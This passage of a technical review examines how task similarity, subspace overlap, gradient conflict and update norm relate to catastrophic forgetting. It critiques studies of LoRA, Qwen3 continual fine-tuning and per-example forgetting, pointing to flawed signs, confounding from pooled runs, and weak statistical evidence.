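Doan and colleagues then replace O with its largest cosine to get an upper bound, and conclude that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. This conclusion seems to contradict the linear result, where identical tasks cause no forgetting, because it is drawn from the bound. Evron and colleagues show that the exact formulas agree for two tasks without regularisation, apart from the factor of ½.

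In their counterexample, task A has one input, (1, 0, 0, 0), and task B has two, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Every input has the label 0.71. After learning A, the model already predicts the shared input's label correctly, so it only has to learn the other input. Learning that input doesn't affect A, so forgetting is zero. The bound is 0.25 because it multiplies the overlap in one direction by the remaining error in another.

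### Why overlap can be harmless or harmful

The two-input model helps explain the apparent disagreement. Forgetting in this model is cos²t · r², where r is the error remaining on B after training on A, whatever the labels are. Without a shared rule, r can stay at 1 at every angle. Forgetting is then 1 at 0 degrees, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees, so more overlap always makes it worse. With a shared rule, r shrinks as overlap grows, so forgetting peaks at 45 degrees.

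In the most extreme case, both tasks have the same input. If the labels are also the same, r is zero and nothing is forgotten. If A's label is 1 and B's is −1, r is −2 and forgetting is 4. The angle is 0 degrees either way, because subspace overlap measures whether the tasks use the same inputs or features, not whether they require different outputs for them.

Principal angles also discard the sign of a gradient. A vector and its opposite span the same line, so the principal angle between two gradients is 0 degrees whether their cosine is 1 or −1. For one example from each task, the inner product of the two loss gradients is the kernel value multiplied by both errors, so its sign gives some information about whether the tasks agree, as long as the error on the old example isn't zero.

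Ibrahim's simulated circuits isolate the effect of agreement between tasks, because both tasks always use the same two input patterns. Ibrahim varied the second task from matching the first to reversing it, and forgetting was greatest at full reversal, where the gradients pointed in opposite directions. In a representative run with the reversed task, the first task's loss rose from 0.081 to 0.494. A compromise task that required an output of 0.5 on both patterns caused much less forgetting.

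The first task requires a higher output on the first pattern than on the second. Across the randomly chosen second tasks, the required output on the first pattern minus that on the second had a correlation of −0.935 with forgetting, so forgetting was greatest when the second task reversed this order. The overlap between inputs was always the same, so it could not have predicted any of this variation. However, these tasks are very small and their desired outputs are easy to compare. There is no equally simple way to compare, for example, medical questions with programming exercises.

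Forgetting also depends on how much of the new task the model learns. When Ibrahim added a strong penalty on changes to the conductances (the circuit's weights), average forgetting fell from 0.257 to 0.036, but the loss on the new task rose from 0.192 to 0.456. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) similarly finds less interference but slower adaptation under LoRA in one training regime. Comparing forgetting at different levels of overlap can therefore mislead if the models learned the new tasks to different degrees.

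### Predicting the change before training

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, combine overlap with the remaining error in an advance predictor. They estimate the change in each output on the old task's inputs as

Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B

K_AB holds the kernel values between the old and new inputs, and K_BB holds those among the new inputs. r_B is the model's outputs on the new task before training, minus the labels, and λ is the strength of an optional penalty on moving the weights. All of these are available before the first training step, but K_AB requires old inputs. In the two-input model, K_AB is cos t and K_BB is 1, so with no penalty the formula gives −(b·e) cos t, the same change as before.

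The formula is exact if training changes only a linear output layer and reaches the minimum of the squared error. Hidekel and Raviv tested this on photographs, using frozen features from three pretrained image networks. The cosine between the predicted and actual changes was 0.994 for one network and within about 0.00001 of 1 for the other two. They attribute the lower cosine to incomplete training. Small networks that they trained in full also gave cosines above 0.99. These results strongly support the predicted direction of change, but a cosine doesn't test the predicted size.

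For size, Hidekel and Raviv compared the overall magnitude of K_AB with forgetting across pairs of tasks. The rank correlation was 0.88 on Split-MNIST, which divides ten handwritten digits into five tasks, and 0.36 on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The Split-MNIST figure comes from three runs on each of ten task pairs, so it is less certain than a figure from 30 independent pairs. Hidekel and Raviv attribute the weaker result on CIFAR-10 to larger departures from the linear approximation. This test also used less information than the full predictor, since the magnitude of K_AB leaves out the remaining error.

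Another experiment shows that which old outputs change depends on the remaining error, r_B, as well as the kernels. On Split-MNIST, 78% of the squared change in the old outputs lay along a single direction. When Hidekel and Raviv replaced r_B with a random vector of the same length and kept the kernels unchanged, the effective number of directions rose from 1.6 to 123, out of 500.

Their comparison of output layers supports the same conclusion. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 99.6 percentage points when all ten digits shared one output layer, but by only 9.4 points when each task had its own. On CIFAR-10, the falls were 85.8 and 16.7 points. The images were the same in both setups, but with a shared layer, training on new digits also teaches the network to stop answering with old ones.

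Separate layers also make the test easier, since the network has to choose only among the old task's classes, but this explains only part of the difference. In a related test, a network with a shared layer learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, after which it assigned every old image to a new digit. Even when the researchers limited the choice to the five old digits, its accuracy was 29.8%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

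Hidekel and Raviv expect the predictor to degrade when the features of a deep network change, when training uses cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for language models), or when errors build up over many tasks. Fine-tuning a language model often involves at least two of these conditions.

### Intermediate similarity in image classifiers and teacher-student networks

Experiments on networks that learn features often find the most forgetting at intermediate task similarity. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on one task and then another, and traced most of the forgetting to the layers nearest the output. Restoring those layers to their values from before the second task recovered much more of the accuracy on the first task than restoring the same number of layers near the input.

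One analysis uses a simplified network in which the second task changes only the last layer. One training step changes the output on an old-task example by at most the product of the step size, the feature overlap and the size of the new task's loss derivatives. Forgetting in this model therefore requires overlap. Overlap isn't sufficient, because training for longer on the same data involves complete overlap and no forgetting.

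Two of their experiments seemed to conflict. In the first, a network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less after training on two more kinds of object than after training on two kinds of animal. In the second, a network learned two kinds of object and two kinds of animal together, and further training on objects hurt its performance on the old object classes more than on the animal classes.

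Ramasesh and colleagues explain this by what each network had learned to represent. Training only on objects doesn't push a network to represent animals very differently, so animals end up at intermediate similarity to objects. Training on both separates them enough to protect the animal classes when the network is later trained on objects. In support of this explanation, they found that adding a category of miscellaneous images to the first task could reduce forgetting. The added category encourages a network to represent unfamiliar images differently. A developer therefore can't judge similarity from the subject of the data alone, because it depends on the features of the particular network.

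Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found a comparable peak when they varied a different kind of similarity. In this setup, a fixed "teacher" network supplies the labels and a "student" network learns to reproduce them. Each of the two tasks had its own teacher with one hidden unit. The student had two hidden units and separate output weights for each task. Both tasks drew their inputs from the same random distribution, so the inputs always overlapped fully. They varied the cosine between the teachers' input weights, which determine the feature each task requires.

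The first task's test error rose only a little when the teachers were identical or unrelated, and more when they were partly similar. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can assign separate hidden units to two unrelated teachers, but has more trouble separating partly similar ones. This mechanism differs from the one in the linear model, so the matching shape doesn't confirm the cos²t · sin²t formula for these networks.

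Lee and colleagues varied the similarity of the features and output weights independently in wider networks, a distinction that *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) also makes in a linear teacher-student model. In the wide networks, the effect of similarity depended on when they measured forgetting. Peak forgetting during training was lowest when the features were unrelated and the output weights were identical, but forgetting at the end of training was lowest when both were identical. Two studies could therefore find opposite effects of similarity if they stopped training at different points. Even repeating the same task could cause temporary forgetting, probably because the student began the second task with new output weights.

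### A proposed law for LoRA

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes that forgetting under LoRA depends mainly on one angle:

forgetting = α sin²θ + β

where θ is the smallest principal angle between the two tasks' gradient subspaces. The fitted values are 1.93 for α and −0.07 for β, so forgetting rises as the subspaces separate and is greatest when they are orthogonal. In the linear model, separation also increases forgetting up to 45 degrees if the tasks share a rule. But forgetting then declines and reaches zero at 90 degrees, where Steele's law puts its maximum.

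The strongest apparent evidence for the law is a correlation of 0.994 between sin²θ and forgetting on synthetic tasks. These tasks were only matrices of artificial gradients, which Steele generated at chosen angles with added noise. The paper describes no labels, loss or trained model for them and doesn't state how forgetting was calculated. If the calculation used the angle or the matrices directly, a correlation near 1 could follow automatically.

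The fitted law adds to this doubt because it gives forgetting of 1.86 at 90 degrees. The paper defines forgetting as a drop in accuracy, which can't exceed 1 as a fraction. Until the calculation is known, the 0.994 is not evidence about forgetting in real networks.

Steele also trained an image model with LoRA on Split-CIFAR100, a set of photographs divided into ten tasks of ten classes each. Across pairs of tasks, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.507, the opposite of what the law predicts. The linear model would suggest a negative correlation, because its shared-rule limit falls from 0.25 to 0.09 over the range of angles tested, about 45 to 71 degrees. The result supports that model only weakly, because there were at most ten task pairs. Steele estimates that a correlation of 0.5 from eight pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.9.

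When Steele calculated the angles separately for each layer, the correlation was 0.525, and it was positive in six of the seven layers. Steele attributes the negative result to task difficulty and treats the per-layer calculation as a correction for it. But a task is equally difficult whichever layer's angle is measured, so splitting the data by layer doesn't control for difficulty. It also doesn't add any task pairs. The layers share the same few measurements of forgetting, so agreement among six of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among six separate experiments.

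The difficulty explanation also predicts the wrong sign. Steele argues that tasks at small angles are easier to transfer between and so cause less forgetting, but then forgetting should increase with angle, and the correlation should be positive rather than −0.507. In the appendix, Steele uses nearly the same argument to explain why the fitted α is positive. The argument can't explain both results, and it doesn't fit the synthetic tasks, because generated matrices have no difficulty that could vary with the angle.

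The proof doesn't support the sign either. It starts from the loss expansion and reaches this bound:

forgetting ≤ ‖g‖ ‖d‖ cos θ + ½L‖d‖²

where g is the old task's gradient, d is the update and L is the largest allowed curvature. This bound is highest at 0 degrees and falls as the subspaces separate. If ‖g‖, ‖d‖ and L are all 1, it falls from 1.5 at 0 degrees to 0.5 at 90 degrees. The next line of the proof replaces the cosine term with one proportional to sin²θ, which rises with separation, and gives no derivation for the change. Steele acknowledges that the sign comes from fitting the data. This leaves the law dependent on the synthetic result, because the real task pairs point the other way.

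Steele makes a similar reversal when describing earlier methods, stating that making new gradients orthogonal to old ones drives sin²θ to zero. At 90 degrees, sin²θ is 1.

The paper also claims that LoRA's rank hardly affects forgetting when the angle is large. In the synthetic tasks, forgetting varied by less than 1% across ranks from 1 to 32. On Split-CIFAR100, forgetting was 8.6 percentage points at rank 4, 13.5 at rank 8 and 12.7 at rank 16, so the choice of rank may matter there.

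### What a sin² bound requires

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *RA-LoRA* reports a proof that forgetting is at most C sin²θ₁, where C is a constant and θ₁ is the smallest principal angle between the new task's gradients and the adapters learned so far. Like Steele's law, this bound rises with separation, but actual forgetting may not, because the bound is only an upper limit.

In the two-input model with a shared rule, forgetting is at most cos²t · sin²t times the squared initial gap. Neither factor can exceed 1, so forgetting also has an upper bound proportional to sin²t and another proportional to cos²t. Both bounds are correct, but the first rises with separation and the second falls, so a bound of either kind can't establish whether overlap and forgetting correlate positively or negatively.

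The sin² bound also holds only if the tasks agree where they overlap. If two tasks have the same input and opposite labels, the angle is 0 degrees and the bound is zero, but forgetting in the example above was 4. This matters for Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's method, which treats a small angle as a sign of low interference. When the angle is small, the method keeps only the part of the new gradient that is orthogonal to the existing adapters. If each subspace is a single line and the angle is 10 degrees, only 17% of the gradient's length remains. This may protect the old task even when the labels conflict, but it would do so because most of the gradient is removed, not because the angle is small.

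## Correlations across fine-tuning runs of language models

Exact calculations like those for the two-input model aren't feasible for a language model, so researchers fine-tune many models, compute the geometric measures for each run and look for correlations with forgetting. Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, computing update norm, gradient cosine, subspace overlap and a new measure called geometry conflict for the same runs.

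The runs used Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Each run trained a model on 14 subjects in sequence, with 1,000 examples per subject. The subjects, such as biology, law and mathematics, are the categories of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Each model went through the sequence once with each of four methods, giving 20 runs. The methods were plain sequential fine-tuning; elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that matter to old tasks; FOREVER, which replays old examples; and AIMMerging, which combines the updates from different tasks. The main correlations use 250 stages from these runs, where a stage is training on one whole subject. A second set uses 1,820 pairs of subjects, 91 from each run.

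Forgetting here is the drop from a subject's best earlier score, so a model can show more forgetting and still finish with higher scores. At the end of the sequence, the 4-billion-weight model averaged 54.6% on the old subjects when trained with EWC and 50.7% after plain fine-tuning. But forgetting was 11.0 points with EWC and 3.5 points with plain fine-tuning, because the EWC model had reached higher scores earlier in the sequence.

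### Subspace alignment and geometry conflict

For a layer with update matrices Δ₁ and Δ₂, the subspace alignment ratio in one order is ‖Δ₁V₂‖ / ‖Δ₁‖, where V₂ holds the main input directions of Δ₂.

Geometry conflict starts from the matrix ΔᵀΔ, which Wang and colleagues call the update's covariance. It records which combinations of inputs the update responds to, and how strongly. They express both tasks' covariances in a shared set of directions, which gives two matrices A and B, and calculate

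conflict = 1 − 2 tr(√(√A B √A)) / (tr A + tr B)

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries and √A is the matrix whose square is A. The result is 0 if the covariances are identical and 1 if they share no directions.

The formula is simpler when each update acts on two inputs separately. If one update has strengths p₁ and p₂ and the other has q₁ and q₂, the conflict is [(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)²] / (p₁² + p₂² + q₁² + q₂²). The alignment ratio in the table uses one main direction per update.

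| One update | Other update | Alignment ratio | Geometry conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.4 |
| (3, 0) | Exact reverse of (3, 0) | 1 | 0 |

As the last row shows, an update and its exact reverse have no geometry conflict, although the second would undo the first. Subspace overlap also fails to distinguish opposite updates, including in real models. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had an overlap of 0.28, measured as the average squared cosine over 16 directions. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, so that training pushed towards the opposite behaviour, the overlap with the original run was still 0.27. Random subspaces had an overlap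 of only 0.04.

The third row of the table shows that geometry conflict also depends on update size. This matters for the state-relative version, which compares a task's update with the model's current state instead of with another task's update. If three equal updates add up along one direction, their total is three times as long as a fourth such update, and the conflict between the total and the fourth is 0.4 even though all four point the same way. The measure can therefore rise just because the model has moved further from where it began. Wang and colleagues report two such measures, the state gap and the global gap, but don't give a separate formula for how the global gap combines its comparisons.

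The alignment ratio has a different problem because its chance level depends on layer width. With 16 main directions, a random update would have a ratio of about 0.125 in a layer with 1,024 inputs and 0.063 in a layer with 4,096. The median ratio in the Qwen3 runs fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest. Some of that fall may be due to wider layers rather than less related updates.

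### The sign of the correlations

Wang and colleagues report forgetting as a positive drop in score in their main text but as a negative number in their tables, where a fall of 12.9 points appears as −0.129. A negative correlation in the tables therefore means that a higher value of the measure goes with more forgetting. Their results for plain fine-tuning confirm this. In the tables, the state gap has a correlation of −0.68 with forgetting, while in the main text, state-relative conflict has positive correlations of 0.60 to 0.79 with the drop in score for the four larger models.

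The table below gives each rank correlation as printed and again with forgetting counted as positive. The rest of this section uses the second convention.

| Measure | As printed | Forgetting positive | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged norm | −0.64 | 0.64 | Not reported |
| Global gap | −0.59 | 0.59 | 0.36 to 0.74 |
| Update norm | −0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 to 0.61 |
| State gap | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
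| Fraction of negative gradient cosines | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.56 |
| Lowest gradient cosine | 0.30 | −0.30 | Not reported |
| Pairwise geometry conflict | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.58 to 0.00 |

Most of the measures correlate with forgetting in the expected direction, but stages with higher pairwise geometry conflict between task updates had less forgetting. This reversal is not visible in the main text, which compares only the sizes of the correlations, not their signs. High geometry conflict can mean that two updates share few directions, which makes the result less surprising, because tasks with no shared directions do not disturb each other in the linear model.

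Wang and colleagues conclude that update norm is only a coarse guide to forgetting and that mismatch with the current state tracks it best. But the merged norm, which appears only in their appendix, correlates more strongly with forgetting than the global gap, their favoured measure. They don't define the merged norm separately, but it is presumably the length of the total merged change to the model. If so, distance from the original weights ranks the stages at least as well as the global gap. They also don't report the global gap's correlation with forgetting among stages of similar norm, which would show whether the gap adds anything to distance.

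Even the best of these measures is only a weak predictor of how many points a model will lose. The Pearson correlations are 0.41 for merged norm, 0.33 for the global gap and 0.28 for update norm. A linear prediction from the global gap would therefore account for about 11% of the variation in forgetting.

The ranking also depends on which outcome is being predicted. When Wang and colleagues replaced forgetting with the average score on old subjects, the lowest gradient cosine ranked first, with a correlation of 0.46, and the global gap had a correlation of −0.28. However, that average score mostly reflects model size, so any measure that differs between small and large models would correlate with it. At the end of training, the score was between 23% and 26% for the smallest model and between 60% and 67% for the largest.

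### How pooling creates and reverses correlations

All of these figures combine four training methods. Combining groups can produce a correlation that none of the groups has, as these invented numbers show.

| Method | Update norms | Points forgotten | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 8, 9, 10 | 6, 5, 4 | −1 |
| Both together | All six | All six | 0.54 |

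Within each method, larger updates go with less forgetting. When the methods are pooled, larger updates seem to go with more forgetting, because plain fine-tuning has both larger updates and more forgetting than replay. Pooling can also produce a correlation when there is none within either method. For example, suppose four replay runs with update norms of 1, 2, 3 and 4 forget 2, 4, 1 and 3 points, and four plain fine-tuning runs with norms of 5, 6, 7 and 8 forget 6, 8, 5 and 7 points. The rank correlation is zero within each method but 0.76 across all eight runs.

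The results of Wang and colleagues for each method suggest that something like this happened.

| Measure | Plain | EWC | FOREVER (replay) | AIMMerging | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update norm | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.06 | −0.33 | 0.48 |
| Fraction of negative gradient cosines | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Pairwise geometry conflict | 0.16 | −0.51 | 0.27 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Global gap | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.59 |

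The pooled correlation between update norm and forgetting is 0.48, but within the four methods it is 0.23, −0.35, 0.06 and −0.33 (the source prints these four values with the opposite sign). Under EWC and AIMMerging, longer updates went with less forgetting, and neither interval includes zero. When the researchers instead split the stages by model size, which leaves the four methods mixed, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.55 for every size. The pooled correlation therefore seems to come mainly from differences between methods. It may help explain why some methods forget more than others, but it doesn't show that a developer who has chosen a method should prefer the run with the shorter update.

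The fraction of negative gradient cosines is more consistent, correlating positively with forgetting under all four methods. But the correlation was only 0.05 under plain fine-tuning, the most common method, compared with 0.53 under EWC. This may be because conflict was rare. For each type of weight matrix, on average only 1–3% of the cosines were negative, and the mean cosine was between 0.57 and 0.65. All 14 subjects use the same multiple-choice format, which may give their gradients a large shared component.

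The global gap correlated most strongly with forgetting under plain fine-tuning (0.70, interval 0.33 to 0.83), where gradient conflict was the weakest predictor. This was the best single result for the state-relative measure, but it did not hold under replay or merging.

The correlation between the alignment ratio and geometry conflict shows the clearest reversal. Updates that overlap more should usually have less geometry conflict, and the correlation was −0.36 under both plain fine-tuning and AIMMerging. It was −0.01 under FOREVER and 0.14 under EWC. Across all pairs, it was 0.27, higher than under any single method. The medians explain much of this. FOREVER had a median alignment ratio of 0.00 and a median conflict of 0.06, while plain fine-tuning and AIMMerging both had a median alignment ratio of 0.12 and a median conflict of 0.82. Combining a group that is low on both measures with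 groups that are higher on both raises the correlation. Wang and colleagues interpret the 0.27 as a sign that the measures are related but not redundant, although it mostly reflects differences between the methods.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, show how much a correlation across training runs can shrink once researchers control for training choices. They trained 108 small language models, varying the number of weights, the amount of text and settings such as batch size. They measured the effective rank of each model's output matrix, which describes how evenly the matrix uses its available directions. Models with higher effective rank tended to have lower loss on held-out text, with a rank correlation of −0.70, but the correlation shrank to −0.13 when the researchers controlled for the training settings.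 Adding effective rank to a forecast based on model size, compute and amount of text did not make it more accurate on models left out of the fitting.

That study measured the geometry of finished models rather than of updates, but the same problem applies. Larger batches, for example, consistently raised effective rank without reliably improving the model. Kulkarni and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on computer code. Afterward, the models had very similar loss on the original kind of text, whatever their effective rank or earlier loss. When all models finish at about the same loss, those that started with the lowest loss must show the largest rise. A measure that only correlates with starting loss could therefore appear to predict forgetting.

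### How replay and merging narrow the range

A method that prevents most forgetting also leaves little variation in forgetting for any measure to explain. Suppose a measure is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four runs, and true forgetting is 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. If errors in testing add 1, −1, −1 and 1 points, measured forgetting is 3, 3, 5 and 9 points, and its Pearson correlation with the measure is 0.91. If merging reduces true forgetting to a tenth (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 points) and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.22, although true forgetting is still exactly proportional to the measure.

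This applies most clearly to AIMMerging. Its average forgetting at the end of the sequence was 0.6 to 1.1 points across the five model sizes, compared with 1.6 to 5.4 for plain fine-tuning and 2.3 to 11.0 for EWC. The global gap's correlation of −0.01 under AIMMerging is therefore weak evidence against the gap as a predictor of forgetting. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation.

But a narrow range of forgetting can't explain all the correlations in the table. It pulls correlations towards zero and makes them noisier, but doesn't systematically turn them negative. Update norm had a correlation of −0.33 with forgetting under AIMMerging (interval −0.52 to −0.15) and −0.35 under EWC, where forgetting varied the most. The fraction of negative gradient cosines still had a correlation of 0.31 under AIMMerging, despite the narrow range.

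### Which old subject suffers

Across the 1,820 pairs, these measures were almost no help in predicting which old ability a new dataset would damage. Pairwise geometry conflict had a correlation of 0.02 (interval −0.01 to 0.05) with the immediate change in the old subject's score. Wang and colleagues tried eight pairwise measures, including alignment ratios and gradient cosines, and none had a correlation above 0.04 in absolute value.

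Pairwise conflict had a pooled correlation of −0.16 with total forgetting, measured from the best earlier score, so more conflict again went with less forgetting. Pooling across methods mattered here too, as the correlation was positive under plain fine-tuning (0.16), EWC (0.07) and FOREVER (0.08), and negative only under AIMMerging (−0.14).

The worst cases suggest why pairwise measures fail. The nine largest drops in the study all occurred when the 4-billion-weight model learned mathematics under EWC. All nine subjects it had already learned lost between 9.1 and 12.9 points. Law lost 9.7 points with a geometry conflict of 0.05, and biology lost 9.1 points with a conflict of 0.82. These similar losses suggest a common cause that a comparison of two subjects would miss, such as a change in how the model worked through or presented its answers.

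The gradient cosines between mathematics and those nine subjects were all positive, between 0.42 and 0.71. A developer who used the cosine's sign as a safety check would have approved the most damaging stage in the study. Forgetting despite a positive cosine is consistent with the loss expansion, in which a positive cosine protects an old task only for short steps.

Geometry conflict and gradient conflict are also highest in different parts of the network. Of the layers with the most geometry conflict, 90% were in the feed-forward blocks or in the matrices that produce attention's values. Of the layers with the most gradient conflict, 85% were in the matrices that produce attention's queries and keys, which determine what each token attends to. Wang and colleagues treat these as complementary kinds of failure, which is possible. But unlike Ramasesh and colleagues, who restored layers to their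 earlier values, they did not measure how much forgetting each layer caused.

### How much evidence the runs contain

The 250 stages amount to far fewer than 250 independent observations. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so a model that has lost 10 points at one stage will probably still show much of that loss at the next. Wang and colleagues account for this in their intervals by resampling whole runs rather than single stages. They also report p-values from shuffling the data, which can give a very different impression.

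The correlation between pairwise conflict and total forgetting has a magnitude of 0.16 and a p-value below 0.001, but its interval extends 0.06 to one side of zero and 0.37 to the other, so its sign is uncertain. The interval is 0.43 wide, as one would expect from roughly 80 independent pairs. If all 1,820 pairs were independent, it would be only about 0.09 wide. The low p-value probably comes from shuffling pairs as if they were independent, and the interval is the better guide.

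Splitting the runs by model size or method leaves even less data, with four runs per size and five per method. For the largest model, update norm had a correlation of 0.55, with an interval from −0.66 to 0.69. The global gap appears to become more reliable with model size, as its correlation rises from 0.16 for the smallest model to 0.86 for the largest, but the interval for the largest is 0.32 to 0.87. These intervals are rough because they come from resampling only four runs.

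All 20 runs also seem to have used the same task order. The stage numbers that Wang and colleagues list for business, law and mathematics (2, 9 and 10) match the subjects' positions in an alphabetical list of the tasks. An effect of training on mathematics therefore can't be separated from an effect of its being the tenth task.

The fixed order matters more because several of the measures probably trend over time. As a model learns more subjects, its total distance from the original weights tends to grow. The drop from the best earlier score also tends to grow, because the best score can only rise. Two quantities that both increase over a sequence will correlate even if neither affects the other. The number of tasks learned so far might predict forgetting as well as the global gap or the merged norm does, and it requires no computation. Wang and colleagues don't include it in their ranking.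 They also don't report how well the global gap correlates with the immediate change at each stage, a comparison that would remove most of the trend.

Testing many measures makes it more likely that one will correlate strongly with forgetting by chance. The appendix ranks eight candidate predictors of forgetting, including a second version of pairwise conflict. If eight measures had no relation to forgetting or to one another, and only the 20 runs counted as independent, the largest of their eight correlations with forgetting would typically be about 0.4 in absolute value. The real candidates are related to one another, which reduces this effect, and the global gap's correlation of 0.59 is well above 0.4. But the order of similar measures at the top of the ranking could easily be due to chance. The intervals for update norm and the global gap overlap from 0.36 to 0.61, and the researchers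 give no interval for the difference between them.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether the measures predict forgetting in new runs, which is the most important missing test. They calculated every correlation on the same runs that they used to compare the measures. They could have fitted a rule to four model sizes and applied it to the fifth, or fitted it to three methods and applied it to the fourth. The results by method suggest that update norm would fail the second test, because a rule learned from plain fine-tuning, that larger updates cause more forgetting, would tend to rank the stages under EWC and AIMMerging in the wrong order. They do use geometry conflict to control a merging method, but that tests an intervention rather than these correlations, and they caution that the measure does not prove what causes forgetting.

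### Evidence from other studies

The closest independent check, *MixSD* (2026), also used Qwen3 models. It trained them on invented facts and digit-by-digit arithmetic rules, either by ordinary fine-tuning or with answers that mix in the model's own likely wording, and measured forgetting on five general benchmarks. Across about 40 checkpoints per model size, the correlation between the squared length of the update and forgetting was 0.34 for the model with 1.7 billion weights, 0.02 for the one with 4 billion and 0.10 for the one with 8 billion.

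Wang and colleagues found stronger rank correlations for update norm at the same sizes (0.47, 0.37 and 0.55). The choice of methods could explain the difference. In *MixSD*, ordinary and mixed training often moved the weights by similar distances but caused very different amounts of forgetting, so pooling them could not produce a strong correlation between distance and forgetting. In the 14-subject study, the methods probably differed in both distance and forgetting. A correlation for update norm therefore depends partly on which methods researchers compare.

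*MixSD* also measured direction. It divided the Fisher-weighted size of the update by the value expected for a random update of the same length, using a diagonal Fisher matrix from 979 benchmark questions. This ratio is close to the alignment factor α of Peng and colleagues, with the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. Its correlations with forgetting were 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. The advantage over distance is clear for the middle model. It is uncertain for the smallest, because even if all 40 checkpoints were independent, the intervals would overlap, at about 0.30 to 0.74 for direction and 0.03 to 0.59 for distance.

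This supports the loss expansion's prediction that the update's direction matters as well as its length. But these correlations also pool runs from different training methods. If mixed training lowers the alignment factor and reduces forgetting, the alignment factor and forgetting will correlate across methods whether or not one causes the other. Correlations within each method would be more informative.

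There is little evidence from other model families. *MixSD* repeats its training on Llama-3.2-1B, which kept 78% of its general score with mixed answers and 21% with ordinary fine-tuning. This shows that the training method works on another family, but the paper reports no correlation between geometry and forgetting for that model. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* covers Llama 3.2 models as well as Qwen2.5, but it compares gradients for individual questions rather than whole runs.

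*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports results for 20 models from many developers, which would make it by far the broadest study. Ten are closed models, such as Claude Fable 5, whose weights the paper describes as inaccessible. Yet it reports their scores after three rounds of fine-tuning, with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size for all 20 models, and doesn't explain how anyone could have done this training. Without an explanation, its results can't count as a replication.

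## Predicting which individual examples are forgotten

Fine-tuning may barely affect a model's performance on most old examples but badly reduce it on a few. If developers knew which examples these were, they could mix them back into the training data, a method called replay. This requires predicting which old examples the model will forget most when trained on a new task, rather than average forgetting over a whole task.

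The first-order term of the loss expansion also applies to single examples. If g is the loss gradient of one old example and d is the update from the new task, the loss on that example rises by about g·d. For one plain gradient step of size η, d is −ηb, where b is the new task's gradient, so the rise is about −η g·b. Unlike g·d, which requires the finished update, g·b can be computed before the update.

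Individual examples can have large gradients even when the old task's average gradient is zero. Suppose two old examples have gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Their average is zero, so the gradient term predicts no change in average loss. But an update of (0.1, 0) raises the loss on the first example by about 0.3 and lowers it on the second by about 0.3. Gradient products could therefore be better at ranking examples by forgetting than at predicting average forgetting on a well-learned task.

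### How correcting one answer changes another

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected one mistake at a time by training BART0 and FLAN-T5, language models with 0.4 to 3 billion weights, and looked for previously correct answers that became wrong. In one case, correcting the answer to a question about public relations made FLAN-T5 wrongly label two questions about losing weight quickly as non-duplicates.

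The two questions are on unrelated subjects, but the correction changed the model's logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) on both. On the public relations question, it lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78, which did no harm because neither word was a plausible answer. About a tenth of the change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the same logits fell by 0.26 and 0.40. "Duplicates" had led "not" by only 0.07 there, so its larger drop put "not" ahead by 0.07.

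Hidekel and Raviv's kernel formula also describes this transfer if the error left to correct is replaced with the observed change in the new example's logits. Computing the exact kernel takes too much computation when all of a language model's weights can change, so Jin and Ren trained a second model to estimate a much simpler kernel. This worked fairly well on BART0 but failed on FLAN-T5.

A less interpretable classifier did better. It converts each example into a vector, multiplies the old example's vector by the new one's, and adds a term for how often earlier corrections had damaged the old example. Jin and Ren tested it on corrections it had not seen in training, so its predictions are forecasts. It needs neither gradients nor the corrected model, but it needs a record of past forgetting for training.

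### A table of tasks and damaged documents

Jin and Ren (2025), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, extended the question from single corrections to whole tasks. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text is public, on each of 85 tasks separately and measured the rise in loss on up to 141,876 pieces of that text. The results form a table of about 12 million entries, with a row for each task and a column for each piece of text. Every run started from the original version of its model, so the table shows forgetting after training on one task rather than on a sequence of tasks.

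For OLMo-1B, they compared forgetting with four measures of how a task and a document are related.

| Measure | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of wording | −0.049 | −0.035 |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.021 | 0.017 |
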